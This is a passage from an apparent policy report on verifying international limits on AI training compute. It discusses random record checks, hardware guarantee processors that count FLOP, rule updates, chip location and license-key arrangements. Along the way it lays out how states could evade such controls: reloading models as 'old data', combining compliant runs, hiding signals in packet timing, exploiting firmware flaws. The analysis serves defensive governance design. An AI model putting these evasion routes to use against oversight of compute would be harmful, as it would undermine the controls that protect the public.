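Exact repetition lets a small number of random checks detect false records. If 1% of the chips in the example agreement secretly work on a forbidden run and the Prover invents records for them, 300 random checks of one day's records have a 95% chance of including at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the stock. This result assumes that the taps miss nothing, that every check of a false record exposes it, and that honest records almost never fail. If 1% of honest records failed for technical reasons, the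 Verifier would see about three failures a day even without a violation.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated room. The working paper cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, three A100s could produce 300 proofs a day. Frontier models are much larger. Current proofs also use whole numbers instead of the chips' own rounded arithmetic, so they don't yet exactly match the chips' computation.

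The network designs are less practical for verifying a limit on training. When a pod of a few hundred chips is used only to answer questions, most of its internal traffic can stay inside the monitored boundary. In a large training run, many pods constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Cankaya's working paper concludes that the boundary would have to be as large as the training cluster, or that the taps would have to sample the fastest links, which nobody has yet shown to be feasible at scale. It also suggests that verifying only the total FLOP of training runs won't rule out covert AI development, and that the record should identify every workload.

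In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify the device for the boundary in more detail. Besides recording commitments, it removes signals from the traffic that a later check would miss, such as messages hidden in the timing of data packets. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus modest materials. They aim to make it infeasible to get the results of undeclared work out through the monitored wires. The device doesn't stop that work from running. They note that it also doesn't settle which workloads should be allowed or deal with undeclared chips.

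Even if results can't leave the machines, a Prover could store them there for later use. The working paper therefore considers verified memory wiping, in which the Verifier has a machine's memory filled with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that still held a hidden model would not have room for all the random data. Wiping a whole pod's fast memory would take tens of minutes, and wiping its disks would take hours. The parties could do this between jobs, so that a Prover who had secretly trained a model would lose it before it could be used. Early experiments are under way, but nobody has shown that the method works against a determined state.

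Apart from wiping, these systems produce evidence that someone must then respond to. In the working paper's scheme, a Prover who cannot supply data matching a commitment fails the challenge outright. If the repeated computation gives a different result, or the clusters' results don't match each other, an investigation follows, because the cause could be a hardware fault or a false declaration. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure for attributing each mismatch to error or malice, but leaves the design of that procedure, and the punishment, to politics.

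A licensing system could provide an automatic first response. The issuer would renew a job's license only if the Prover had answered all challenges about the previous period, and an unexplained mismatch would stop the chips involved until the investigation ended. With one-day licenses and 300 checks a day, a forbidden run on 1% of the stock would probably lose its chips within about two days, with less than 1% of its work done. This requires checks that work for training as well as inference, and chips that stop running without a valid license even if their owner wants them to continue.

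## Rules that the hardware enforces by itself

Someone still has to grant or refuse each license, and may do so slowly, wrongly or for political reasons. The parties can avoid this by agreeing on a rule once and storing it in the hardware, which then blocks forbidden computations without anyone deciding each case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The paper is the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency.

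### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

A flexHEG adds a guarantee processor to an AI chip and surrounds both with a tamper-resistant enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small separate chip that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can record, encrypt or block what passes between them. A chip's owner can use the device only to prove claims about the chip's past work. If the parties want enforcement, the guarantee processor also stores a set of rules and stops the AI chip from breaking them.

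The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the AI chip, and its design can be public. A state that distrusts a foreign AI chip may therefore still trust its guarantee processor. For an early version, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) favors adapting the network card, which operators can replace and which handles traffic between a server and the rest of the data center. It roughly estimates that, excluding delays, encrypting this traffic would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting the much faster links between neighboring chips would take about 3%.

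David Dalrymple, who first proposed flexHEGs, envisioned chips that would enforce a flawless, internationally agreed ruleset entirely by themselves, without any authority needing to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably infeasible for early versions, both technically and politically. The more modest design can still do much to enforce a rule as simple as a limit on training runs.

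### How the hardware stops a forbidden run

A separate counter on each chip can't enforce the limit in the example agreement. In a forbidden run on the full stock, each chip contributes only 10^20 FLOP, which is what it would do in any 2.9 days of lawful work. The guarantee processors have to add up all the computation behind a single result. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, an attempt at a forbidden run would go like this:

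1. The state restarts its million chips, which clears their memory. Each guarantee processor gives itself a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. The state loads its training data. Since it could hide a partly trained model among the files, the processors accept a large file only if an auditor has vouched for it or if its cryptographic fingerprint has been on record for a long time, such as three months.
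3. Training starts. Whenever a chip sends a result to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip that contributed to the result and the FLOP each one had performed.
4. The receiving processor merges this log with its own. If a chip appears in both, the processor keeps the higher count.
5. After about 2.9 days, the counts add up to nearly 10^26. Further work would take the total over the limit, so the guarantee processors halt the run.

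The logs list each chip separately to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single running total, B would report 3,000 to A, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. The separate entries take up only about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

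The state ends up with a lawful model, trained on slightly less than the limit of 10^26 FLOP. Nobody has to detect the attempt to exceed the limit, convince other governments or choose a punishment.

The waiting period for outside data is a weak point. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a state would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by restarting ten times from its last saved model, though 27 months would be enough, since ten runs have only nine waits between them. But the state can wait in advance. It could train a lawful model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, record its fingerprint, and load it as "old data" three months later, resetting its FLOP count to zero. From then on, it could pass the limit within seven hours of deciding to, just as it could without the rule.

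The parties could close this gap by requiring that models above a certain size be encrypted before they leave the enclosures. Only other chips with guarantee processors could decrypt them, so the state could reload a model only together with its log. Petrie and colleagues list such a restriction among the rules a flexHEG could enforce. This restriction would be better than having auditors examine every large file, which would bring back the intrusive inspections that the rule was supposed to replace.

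### Caps on bandwidth

Hardware can enforce a cruder limit, which requires no counting, by restricting how fast groups of chips exchange data. This makes it hard for a state to combine many groups for one large run. Ansari describes a proposal, which goes back to a request for comment by the US Commerce Department, to let chips communicate freely inside an authorized pod but at less than one gigabyte per second with anything outside it. A forbidden run confined to a single pod of 1,000 chips would take about eight years.

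Newer training methods weaken this limit because they let distant groups of chips work separately most of the time. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1, spread across several continents, synchronized only once every 38 minutes. In that time, a link that carries one gigabyte per second can move about 2,300 gigabytes, several times the size of a 500-gigabyte model. At one megabyte per second, sending such a model once would take almost six days. That would hinder training, although a violator would compress the data to reduce the delay. The slower link could still carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text per second. A strict cap might therefore suit pods that only answer written questions, but it would rule out many scientific simulations and most work with video.

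Ansari found no published analysis of what bandwidth cap would prevent the largest training runs while permitting legitimate computing. A cap may be more useful as a condition for an exemption. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a small cluster with a slow enough outside connection could be allowed to run any workload, because it could contribute little to a dangerous project.

### What a chip can check

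Limits on the size of a training run suit automatic enforcement because a short log is enough to check them. The number of connected chips and the amount of training data are also fairly easy to check. Most other rules require a record of the operations themselves. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of such records per second. A million chips would produce 10 gigabytes per second, too much for any one device to store, so the guarantee processors would have to split the analysis.

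For less exact rules, such as a ban on a certain training technique, software could classify workloads by their typical patterns. It would sometimes block lawful work and sometimes let forbidden work through. A state could also keep changing a forbidden workload until the classifier accepted it. If the hardware blocked attempts without reporting them, the state could learn about the classifier from each failure without alerting the Verifier. The guarantee processors should therefore report blocked attempts, at least for rules that rely on classification.

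No such check can determine the purpose of a computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches software for security flaws, where the computation can be identical whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Guarantee processors also can't track what happens to results once they leave the hardware. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP per training run, a developer could train ten networks with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each and later combine them into one system that passes each question to the most suitable network. Each run would comply, but the whole system would have used nine times the limit. Petrie and colleagues expect the smaller size of the networks to restrict how capable such a system could become, but they recommend setting the limits low enough to account for such combinations.

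These gaps lead to a mixed design, in which the hardware blocks what it can detect and developers report the rest. Under the example agreement, the guarantee processors could stop any run that reaches 10^26 FLOP, while developers of models above 10^25 FLOP would report safety tests and intended uses. A regulator could search the reports for suspicious patterns, such as ten similar runs at the same time. The reports needn't reveal much, since the processors can combine their logs into a signed statement that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without giving the exact number.

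### Who can change the ruleset

The parties will want to change the rules, if only to lower the limit as algorithms improve. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third of the ARIA reports, proposes a procedure for this. In the basic version, a guarantee processor accepts a new ruleset only if every approver has signed it. The approvers would be major states or groups of states. Each ruleset expires after a set time, such as three months, so that owners can't keep an old one forever. If no valid ruleset replaces it, the chip locks or falls back to a small set of permanently allowed computations.

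Because the ruleset expires, any one approver can stop all the industry's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the existing ruleset. But if a single approver can extend it, a state could publicly sign a stricter ruleset and secretly extend the old one for its own data centers.

The example agreement has only two approvers, so its parties have to accept one of these problems or add a third approver, perhaps a group of smaller states. Under majority rule, two of the three could still threaten to withhold an extension from the third. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and can't approve two conflicting rulesets, but they leave the details to further research.

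Even an update made in good faith can give one side an advantage if the other installs it first. Suppose the parties halve the limit to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A state that installs the new ruleset three months after its rival could use its full stock of chips to complete 31 runs at the old limit in that time. The update should therefore take effect everywhere on the same date, which the guarantee processors could enforce with their internal clocks.

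The parties could also build chips whose rules can be loosened but never tightened. This would protect chip owners against later abuse, but it works only if the parties begin with very strict rules.

### What inspectors would look for

If the hardware enforces the limit, inspectors need to check that each guarantee processor is genuine, intact and running the agreed ruleset, rather than find out what the chips computed. This eases the transparency-security tradeoff, because inspectors can examine a seal without learning anything about the model on the chips. Much of their work moves to design offices and factories.

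Design review has to come first, since a flaw in the design would be in every chip. Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial security chips are good enough, because manufacturers work under time pressure and design against milder threats. A state might also suspect that the design contains a deliberate weakness, as people have suspected of two American encryption standards. Experts from both sides could develop the enclosure and processor together and justify every choice to each other, which would make a hidden weakness harder to introduce.

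If the two sides can't work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Neither side would then need to trust the other's processor to detect violations. But one side could rig its processor to force a disagreement and lock the rival's chip, a risk that Petrie and Aarne also point out.

Aarne and Petrie want factories to have cameras, permanent representatives of each bloc, tests by someone other than the manufacturer, and random assignment of devices to customers. They would also examine a random sample of perhaps one in 1,000 finished devices in detail. If 1,000 devices have a secret backdoor, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is 63%. With 10,000 such devices, enough for a forbidden run in 290 days, the chance is over 99.9%. Even if examiners recognize only half of the backdoors in the sample,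 the chance that they find at least one is still about 99%. Sampling is of little use against theft, because a single compromised device may be enough to extract a valuable model, and the chance that the sample contains that device is only one in 1,000.

Giving inspectors access to factories is also a political problem, because most advanced AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and Beijing and Taipei would both have to agree to Chinese inspectors there. Guarantee processors that the parties add to finished AI chips might avoid part of this problem, because another factory could make them.

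After delivery, inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips to look for signs of tampering. The devices could also log when they are off, so that the owner has to explain long gaps when someone might have opened the enclosure.

In theory, good enough devices would need no supervision after they left the factory. Aarne and Petrie think that a mature system might let most AI compute go largely untracked and uninspected. That would require an enclosure that withstands every attack, a ruleset that blocks every violation, and no danger from chips without guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie consider it very unlikely that all three conditions will hold when states first rely on the technology. States would therefore still need a register of chip owners at first. Inspectors can't draw a random sample of chips without one, and where the hardware can't recognize a violation, other states can hold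 someone responsible only if they know whose chips were involved.

### Hardware that only reports

The same guarantee processors could check the same limit but only report the result, leaving the response to other states. Aarne and Petrie conclude that this reporting-only agreement would probably be more stable than one the hardware enforces.

Aarne and Petrie's argument depends on how far ahead a violator can get. If chips report but don't enforce the limit, the lead stays small because the other side can respond the same day. If the hardware enforces the limit, one state could secretly discover a software flaw that unlocks all its chips while its rival's chips still obey the rules. The rival can't change those rules without the violator's signature, and its chips may stop altogether if the ruleset expires without an extension. In the example agreement, the violator could complete 31 forbidden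 runs in 90 days while its rival looked for a way to unlock its own hardware. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a disaster could keep important states from signing.

Another advantage of hardware enforcement is that no government can leave the agreement overnight, because none can rewrite the ruleset alone. A state that makes its own chips could still leave gradually by producing new ones without guarantee processors, but the others would have time to react. A sudden race is therefore less likely than it would be after a reporting-only agreement collapsed. However, the danger of such a race may also help hold a reporting-only agreement together. In the stability model with a winner's payoff of 1.5, if the risk of catastrophe rises from 10% to 25%, a state needs an 89% chance of winning, instead of 74%, to gain from defecting.

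Aarne and Petrie say their conclusion reverses if breaking the rules for a short time could give a state a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe, because other states' freedom to respond would then be worthless. They reason that with nearly continuous monitoring, the violator would have to succeed within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025.

That window seems too narrow because it includes the time needed to notice a violation but not the time a government needs to believe the report and abandon its own restraint. If reports arrive daily and the decision takes a week, the violator has eight days, enough for two forbidden runs on its full stock and most of a third. Reporting-only agreements are therefore vulnerable to any advantage a state could secure in about a week. A government could shorten the delay by deciding in advance how it will respond, but it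 would then sometimes respond to a false alarm.

The comparison also depends on how a state cheats. A flaw that lets a state take over its guarantee processors would probably also let it falsify reports. Under either kind of agreement, the rival would then not know about the violation until its intelligence services discovered it. If that took 60 days, the violator would have time for 20 forbidden runs. Having unrestricted chips would help the rival only after the discovery.

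Aarne and Petrie's model covers what a state gains by defecting, but not how often it has the opportunity. If the hardware only reports, a state can defect at any time, and one reckless government is enough to end the agreement. If the hardware enforces a ruleset, a state first has to find a flaw. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that some government abandons a reporting-only agreement, and a 2% chance that one side finds and uses a flaw in the enforcing hardware. Over ten years, the first agreement has a 40% chance of failing and the second an 18% chance. These numbers are invented, and the second kind of failure would be worse for the victim, but the example shows that either approach could turn out to be better. For new hardware that few people have tried to break, the chance of a serious flaw is surely much higher than 2% a year, which is a good reason to begin with reporting.

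Petrie and colleagues also describe a compromise they call binding commitments. The owner of a chip voluntarily locks it to a ruleset for a fixed period, and others can verify the lock. Two states could take turns committing part of their stocks and renew each commitment before it ran out, so a missing renewal would be a warning. A state whose rival had found a flaw would regain the use of its chips at the end of the period, without anyone's signature. With 30-day commitments, the violator would have time for at most ten forbidden runs before then, instead of 31. The drawback is that either state can leave after 30 days.

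### How close the hardware is

Nobody had built a complete flexHEG and tested it against physical attack when Ansari published the taxonomy of 20 governance mechanisms in April 2026. The ratings for some of the most relevant mechanisms are below.

| Ansari's rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Inspections of data centers, coarse monitoring of power use, export controls |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, limits on a cluster's external network |
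| Requires research and development | FLOP counters on the chip, flexHEG verification, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Bandwidth caps inside chips, training runs that start only after several states sign |

A treaty between rivals would benefit most from the mechanisms in the lower half of the table. Ansari expects the most important ones to take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy widely. Requiring them in new chips is easiest while a few companies make all the advanced ones, which Ansari estimates could change between 2032 and 2036. In the worst case, the hardware would be ready just as the chance to require it disappeared. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, so they don't cover secret work by governments or chip companies.

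Researchers have tested some of the parts. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power consumption in fine detail, but they report no results. The 2026 laboratory monitor discussed earlier, which reads a GPU's supply current, detected forbidden training within seconds. Petrie and colleagues also cite a prototype, based on existing confidential computing, that let an evaluator test a model without seeing it and without showing the developer the test. All of these provide information that a guarantee processor could use, but none blocks a computation in a chip whose owner is trying to break the lock.

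Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies are building this decade. That no longer looks achievable for versions integrated into the AI chip. They estimate that these would need 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work until they replaced older chips at the frontier. Add-on parts for existing servers, or a firmware update, might take two to four years if integration proved easy.

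The counting rule is a small part of the work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that basic checks, such as adding up FLOP, would take about four person-years, while designing a trustworthy guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 and producing an accurate record of what the chips are doing would take roughly 24. They estimate that an outside research project would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is little compared with the cost of a large data center. Cooperation may be a bigger obstacle than money, since chip manufacturers or data center operators would have to help install even a finished guarantee processor in the machines.

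## Where chips and license keys are held, and what each side keeps if it leaves

Every chip, seal and monitoring device in an agreement is on some state's territory, and that state can take it by force. Harack and colleagues give the example of an embassy, which the host state could seize even though the embassy's own state may guard it. They conclude that every verification scheme must assume a state can leave the agreement this way, even if nobody expects it to.

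A host has less drastic advantages too. It controls which people and equipment reach the site and can monitor the signals that come out, so it can be fairly confident that nobody is stealing its data there. The other party has to worry that the host will steal its data. The location of the chips therefore affects both how well the Verifier can check them during the agreement and what each side keeps when it ends.

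### Chips on the owner's territory

Suppose the million chips in the example agreement are in 100 data centers of 10,000 each, all run by their owner. The Verifier can count the chips, seal the monitors and check samples of the work, but it needs access to 100 buildings that the owner guards. A state that leaves the agreement expels the inspectors and keeps all its hardware. Unless its chips need licenses from abroad, only an attack can then stop it from completing a forbidden run in 2.9 days.

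The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would gather chips in fewer places. Each party has 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. Owners keep their chips, and large data centers can stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster may have to ship it to a larger building and use it remotely, as cloud customers do. Each party submits a register of its clusters, with locations and serial numbers where available, and updates it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the approval of the treaty's technical body. Broken chips count as working ones until that body certifies their destruction, which makes it harder to divert good chips by reporting them as broken.

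Fewer sites are easier to inspect, but also easier to attack. To stretch a forbidden run to 90 days, an attacker would have to disable 97 of the 100 sites. If the same chips were held in 20 sites of 50,000, it would have to disable only 20, though it could not spare any, because a single surviving site could finish the run in 58 days. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a state has less reason to attempt a forbidden run if it expects others to disable its chips. The chips' owner may well disagree, because it has to tell its rival where those few sites are.

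Consolidation alone doesn't reduce what a departing state keeps, so the draft treaty adds a rule for withdrawal. During the 12-month notice period, the state must send its large clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or make them permanently inoperable, under the other parties' supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they readily found in earlier treaties. The rule could work for a state that has lost interest in AI or wants to avoid a confrontation. But a state leaving to carry out a forbidden run would keep its chips, and the others would again have to choose between sanctions and force.

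### How a neutral data center works

The parties could instead put chips in a neutral data center controlled by a third state or an international institution. Both the Prover and the Verifier have checked this data center and continue to monitor it. In Harack and colleagues' version, layers of security checks ensure that nothing enters or leaves in normal operation unless both sides agree. Ideally, the host country is not closely aligned with either side.

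They mainly propose using the neutral site to check work done elsewhere. The Prover trains a model at home on hardware that publishes commitments to its data, and later sends the encrypted data to the site. Software there confirms that the data match the commitments, runs the Verifier's secret tests, gives both sides the result and deletes the data. Such a site can be small, but it does little to discourage exit because the Prover keeps its training chips at home.

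A neutral data center could also host AI development itself. The Verifier's tests could then run on neighboring machines, so models would not have to leave the building to be tested, and hackers would have fewer opportunities. Harack and colleagues expect the Verifier to trust such a site more than one the Prover runs, however hard the Prover tries to be open. A state that left the agreement would lose access to the chips there.

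The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran also relied on where material was held. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia that December, so that it could not quickly enrich the material further for a weapon.

Harack and colleagues write that the security problems of a neutral data center have no publicly known robust solutions, and that opening the site to checks by both sides makes them harder to solve. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list even small clusters that both sides can physically secure as an open research problem.

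Confidential computing, which is supposed to hide each side's data from the other, depends on the chip's manufacturer. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key, and publishes certificates vouching for the matching public key. If the secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, nobody can rely on the chip's signatures. The paper's examples are Intel and AMD products, so in an agreement between the United States and China, China would be trusting American companies to resist pressure from their own government.

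Where the chips are held also affects who has physical access to them. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show customers that their confidential work is running in a trusted facility, but it assumes that the cloud provider doesn't physically attack the machines. That may be reasonable for a company renting servers from a large provider. Between rival states, such attacks are much of the problem. Harack and colleagues warn that a state with access to the hardware might steal data or change how the system behaves. Guards and inspectors would have to provide the protection that the chips can't guarantee.

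The parties could disconnect the site from outside networks, which would prevent most remote attacks, but they would still need to get some information out to monitor it. Each side might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the building. This would be a nuisance in a center that only checks copies, but in one that hosts development, either side could use the right to destroy the other's most valuable model.

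Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately. They note that inspecting every inch of an existing building might take up some of the time saved by not building a new one. A center that only checks work is the more realistic first project because it can be small and largely disconnected.

### Finding a neutral host

A neutral country may contain few neutral data centers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that 537 involved another country's government or companies. US companies had a role in only 27% of the projects, but theirs made up 93% of the total value of projects designated for AI. In a crisis, an American operator or supplier might have to follow US government orders, whatever the host government wanted. The parties would therefore have to examine a data center's ownership and supply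 contracts as well as the host's foreign policy.

According to Harack and colleagues, a country gains little power by hosting a center that only checks work, especially if there are several centers in different countries. This is much less true of large development sites. If both states in the example agreement put 60% of their chips in one country, that country would hold 1.2 million chips, more than either state owns. It could seize them and, if it got them working, complete a forbidden run in 2.4 days. If the chips were split evenly among ten countries, each would hold 120,000 and need 24 days, but the parties would have to trust ten governments and guard ten sites.

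| Location of the chips | What the Verifier can check | What the owner loses by leaving | Who could seize or attack them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's data centers | Chip counts, seals and samples of work, at many sites the owner guards | No hardware | The owner can seize them; a rival would have to attack many sites |
| A few declared sites at home | The same, with fewer sites to watch | No hardware, unless others disable it | The owner can seize them; a rival has a short list of targets |
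| Neutral data center | Everything that enters or leaves the building | The chips, and any models stored only there | The host can seize them; either party or an outsider could attack |

### The day after leaving

The next table shows what a state can do with its remaining chips if it leaves the example agreement and the host countries freeze its chips abroad. The fourth column applies if the state starts a run secretly and a report reveals it one day later.

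| Share of chips abroad | Chips at home | Time for a forbidden run | Time left after the report | Complete runs in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 1.9 days | 31 |
| 30% | 700,000 | 4.1 days | 3.1 days | 21 |
| 60% | 400,000 | 7.2 days | 6.2 days | 12 |
| 97% | 30,000 | 96 days | 95 days | 0 |

Putting 60% of the chips abroad gains the other governments a little over four days. If the state seizes its sites openly, they know at once and have 7.2 days to respond. That is enough time to hold an emergency meeting and carry out a prepared response, but not enough for sanctions to work. The demands on monitoring hardly change. Inspectors who visit weekly might discover a secret run with only about five hours left. For a 90-day warning, the state would have to keep about 97% of its chips abroad, which no major power is likely to accept.

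The figures also assume that the state has no trained model to build on. If it already had a lawful model trained to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a state with 60% of its chips abroad would need only 17 more hours. It would lose that head start if the model were stored only in the neutral data center. Rules on where models may be stored can therefore add more warning time than moving the chips does, as long as no copy gets out.

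Chips abroad do more to discourage a state from leaving than to slow it down afterward. In Aarne and Petrie's model of a race, a defector whom the other side notices at once has about a 50% chance of winning, so with a 10% risk of catastrophe the agreement is stable only if the state values winning at less than 2.2 times the agreement. Suppose, as a crude rule, that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the chips that both sides can use. A state that leaves with 40% of its stock, while its rival keeps everything, has a chance of

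0.4 / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 29%.

The agreement is now stable unless the state values winning more than 3.9 times as much as the agreement. With 30% of the chips abroad, the limit is 2.7. The real odds of winning would also depend on algorithms and people, but the direction of the effect is plausible. Faster monitors could not produce this effect.

The calculation holds only if the hosts keep serving the state that stayed. If they froze both sides' chips, each state would have 400,000 left and the odds would return to 50%. The agreement should therefore specify who may use the chips after a breakup. But the hosts would then have to decide which state broke the agreement, and each state would probably blame the other.

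### Who holds the license keys

License keys can have a similar effect on chips that stay in their own country, because a state can make little use of a chip that needs a signed permission it can't get. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes license renewal as a pause button for AI development and concludes that verification depends on whether a trusted authority controls renewal. Two rivals may not agree on any such authority, in which case the remaining options are the three arrangements that Harack and colleagues compare.

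If the Prover holds the keys, the Verifier has to monitor everything that leaves the licensing computers, to see every license, and test that chips stop working without one. This gives the Verifier a good record of licenses while the agreement lasts, but the Prover can license all its chips on the day it leaves. With all its chips at home, it can then complete a forbidden run in 2.9 days, the same time it would take without licensing.

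When the Verifier holds the keys, it knows which licenses it has issued, but it still has to test the locks and check that the chips accept no other key. If the Prover leaves, its chips run until their last licenses expire. Even one-day licenses give it time to finish a model already trained to 9 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep using the chips after that, the Prover has to break the locks. Harack and colleagues think this could be easy if the locks are on racks or pods, and extremely hard if they are part of a mature chip design.

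The Prover's main risk under this arrangement is that the Verifier withholds licenses for reasons unrelated to the agreement, such as a trade dispute. The Prover would want a signed record of every request and refusal so it could show other governments that it had done nothing wrong. Aarne and Petrie see a further danger if one bloc designs the processors that govern the other's chips, because the designing bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

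Two states can make this risk mutual by holding the license keys for each other's chips. If one stops signing licenses, the other can stop too, and if licenses last one day, both stocks of chips are idle within about a day. Harack and colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence, which also depends on each side being vulnerable to the other. Scher and colleagues mention a harsher option, a killswitch that would let each side permanently shut off the other's clusters.

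Licenses seem safer than killswitches. A state can reverse a mistaken refusal to sign a license, but it can't revive chips that a killswitch has destroyed. A state could also free its own chips by destroying its rival's killswitch, whereas destroying the license keys its rival holds would soon switch its own chips off. A third country might still attack the keys to disable someone else's chips. Mutual vulnerability would also fail badly if one state secretly learned to run its chips without licenses, because it could then stop signing its rival's licenses and have the only working chips.

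### Splitting the keys among five holders

The power to sign licenses can also be shared. Petrie's firmware design already allows for licenses signed by more than one regulator, and standard cryptography can require any chosen number of key holders to take part in signing. Suppose five holders each have an independent 2% chance per year of losing their key.

| Signatures needed | Holders who can block licenses | Holders who can issue licenses without the rest | Yearly chance that lost keys stop all licenses |
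|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Any 1 | None | 9.6% |
| 4 of 5 | Any 2 | Any 4 | 0.4% |
| 3 of 5 | Any 3 | Any 3 | 0.008% |

If all five must sign, each holder has a veto. One missing key stops every license, so an attacker has to destroy only one of the five locations. If three signatures are enough, two holders can lose their keys or refuse to sign without stopping any licenses. But three holders can license a state's chips against the wishes of the other two, or cut the state off by refusing together. The probabilities in the table cover only accidents. Political refusals would be far more common in a crisis, and they would tend to come from several holders at once.

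Even experts can lose keys by accident. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that an association of academic cryptographers could not count the votes in its election because one of three trustees had lost a key. The system required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude. The association decided to repeat the vote with a system that needs only two of the three keys, which protects against a lost key but lets two trustees collude.

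If each license lasts one day, losing the license key would stop a million chips within a day. The chips might stay off if they could not accept a replacement key. If they could accept one, whoever was able to install it would ultimately control the chips.

The Verifier's task also depends on how many signatures a license needs. When all five holders must sign and the Verifier is one of them, no valid license can exist without its knowledge, so the Verifier only has to guard its own key and test that chips stop working without a license. When three signatures are enough, the other holders can issue licenses without telling the Verifier. It then needs a complete record of signed licenses from every holder, and should compare it with the licenses that the chips report using. It also has to watch for private deals between the Prover and the other holders.

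In an agreement between two states, the number of keys each one gets matters just as much. Say that each holds two keys and a neutral body holds the fifth. If a license needs three signatures, the neutral body decides every dispute, because the Prover can license its own chips with the neutral body's signature but not without it. Requiring four signatures gives each state a veto, since the other three keys are not enough, and still allows licensing if any one key is lost. But the neutral body can then no longer protect the Prover if the Verifier unfairly refuses to sign.

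A state can seize any license key stored on its territory, just as it can seize chips. If the neutral body kept its key in the Prover's capital, the Prover could seize it and hold three keys, enough under the three-signature rule to license all its chips after leaving the agreement.

Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, to guard against abuse. Licensing can easily violate this principle, since chips stop unless their licenses are signed. If all five key holders must sign, any one of them can enforce the agreement, or abuse it, by not signing. The three-signature rule satisfies the principle because the chips stop only if at least three holders don't sign.

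### Whether leaving should be costly

A state that puts chips abroad or lets a rival hold its license keys gives the others a reason to believe its promises, since it would suffer if it broke them. Harack and colleagues argue that an agreement whose members can leave without losing anything is less robust to shocks unless it has some other form of enforcement. The prospect of losses also helps a state resist temporary temptations. A new government or a sudden lead in algorithms might make a forbidden run look attractive for a few months, but a state that would lose 60% of its chips has more reason to wait.

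The threat of losing assets abroad doesn't always restrain a determined government. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank reserves, but the war continued. Russia may not have expected such a large loss, which is an argument for stating in advance what a country would lose by leaving the agreement.

The argument for letting states leave without losing much is that they may otherwise refuse to join. Harack and colleagues write that when the United States considered sharing technology to secure Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, Pakistan worried that the technology might let Washington stop it from using its own weapons, and no available method could settle that doubt. A government that suspects a safety device contains a hidden off switch is unlikely to welcome a known off switch in all its AI chips.

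Iran acquired a 10% share in a French uranium enrichment plant in the 1970s but never received enriched uranium from it. Iranian officials later cited this as a reason to enrich at home. A state that doubts its access to chips held abroad has a similar reason to build a secret stock.

Penalties for leaving can also hurt the victim of a violation. If one state cheats, the other may want to abandon its own limits in response. With 60% of its chips frozen abroad, it has less to respond with, and the cheater knows this. A penalty that applied only to the violator would solve the problem, but it would require a judge whom both sides accept.

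Harack and colleagues suggest that the parties could start with a small share of their compute in neutral territory and increase it step by step, at the same pace. If each state in the example agreement moved 5% of its stock every three months, both would reach 60% in three years. If one state stopped cooperating, the other would have given up at most one step more, or 50,000 chips. This seems the best compromise between the two positions. States could join while they would still lose little by leaving, and they would accept a larger potential loss only after seeing how the hosts and the other party behave. However, this approach offers little protection in the first year, when trust is lowest.

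### Exposed development sites and protected military chips

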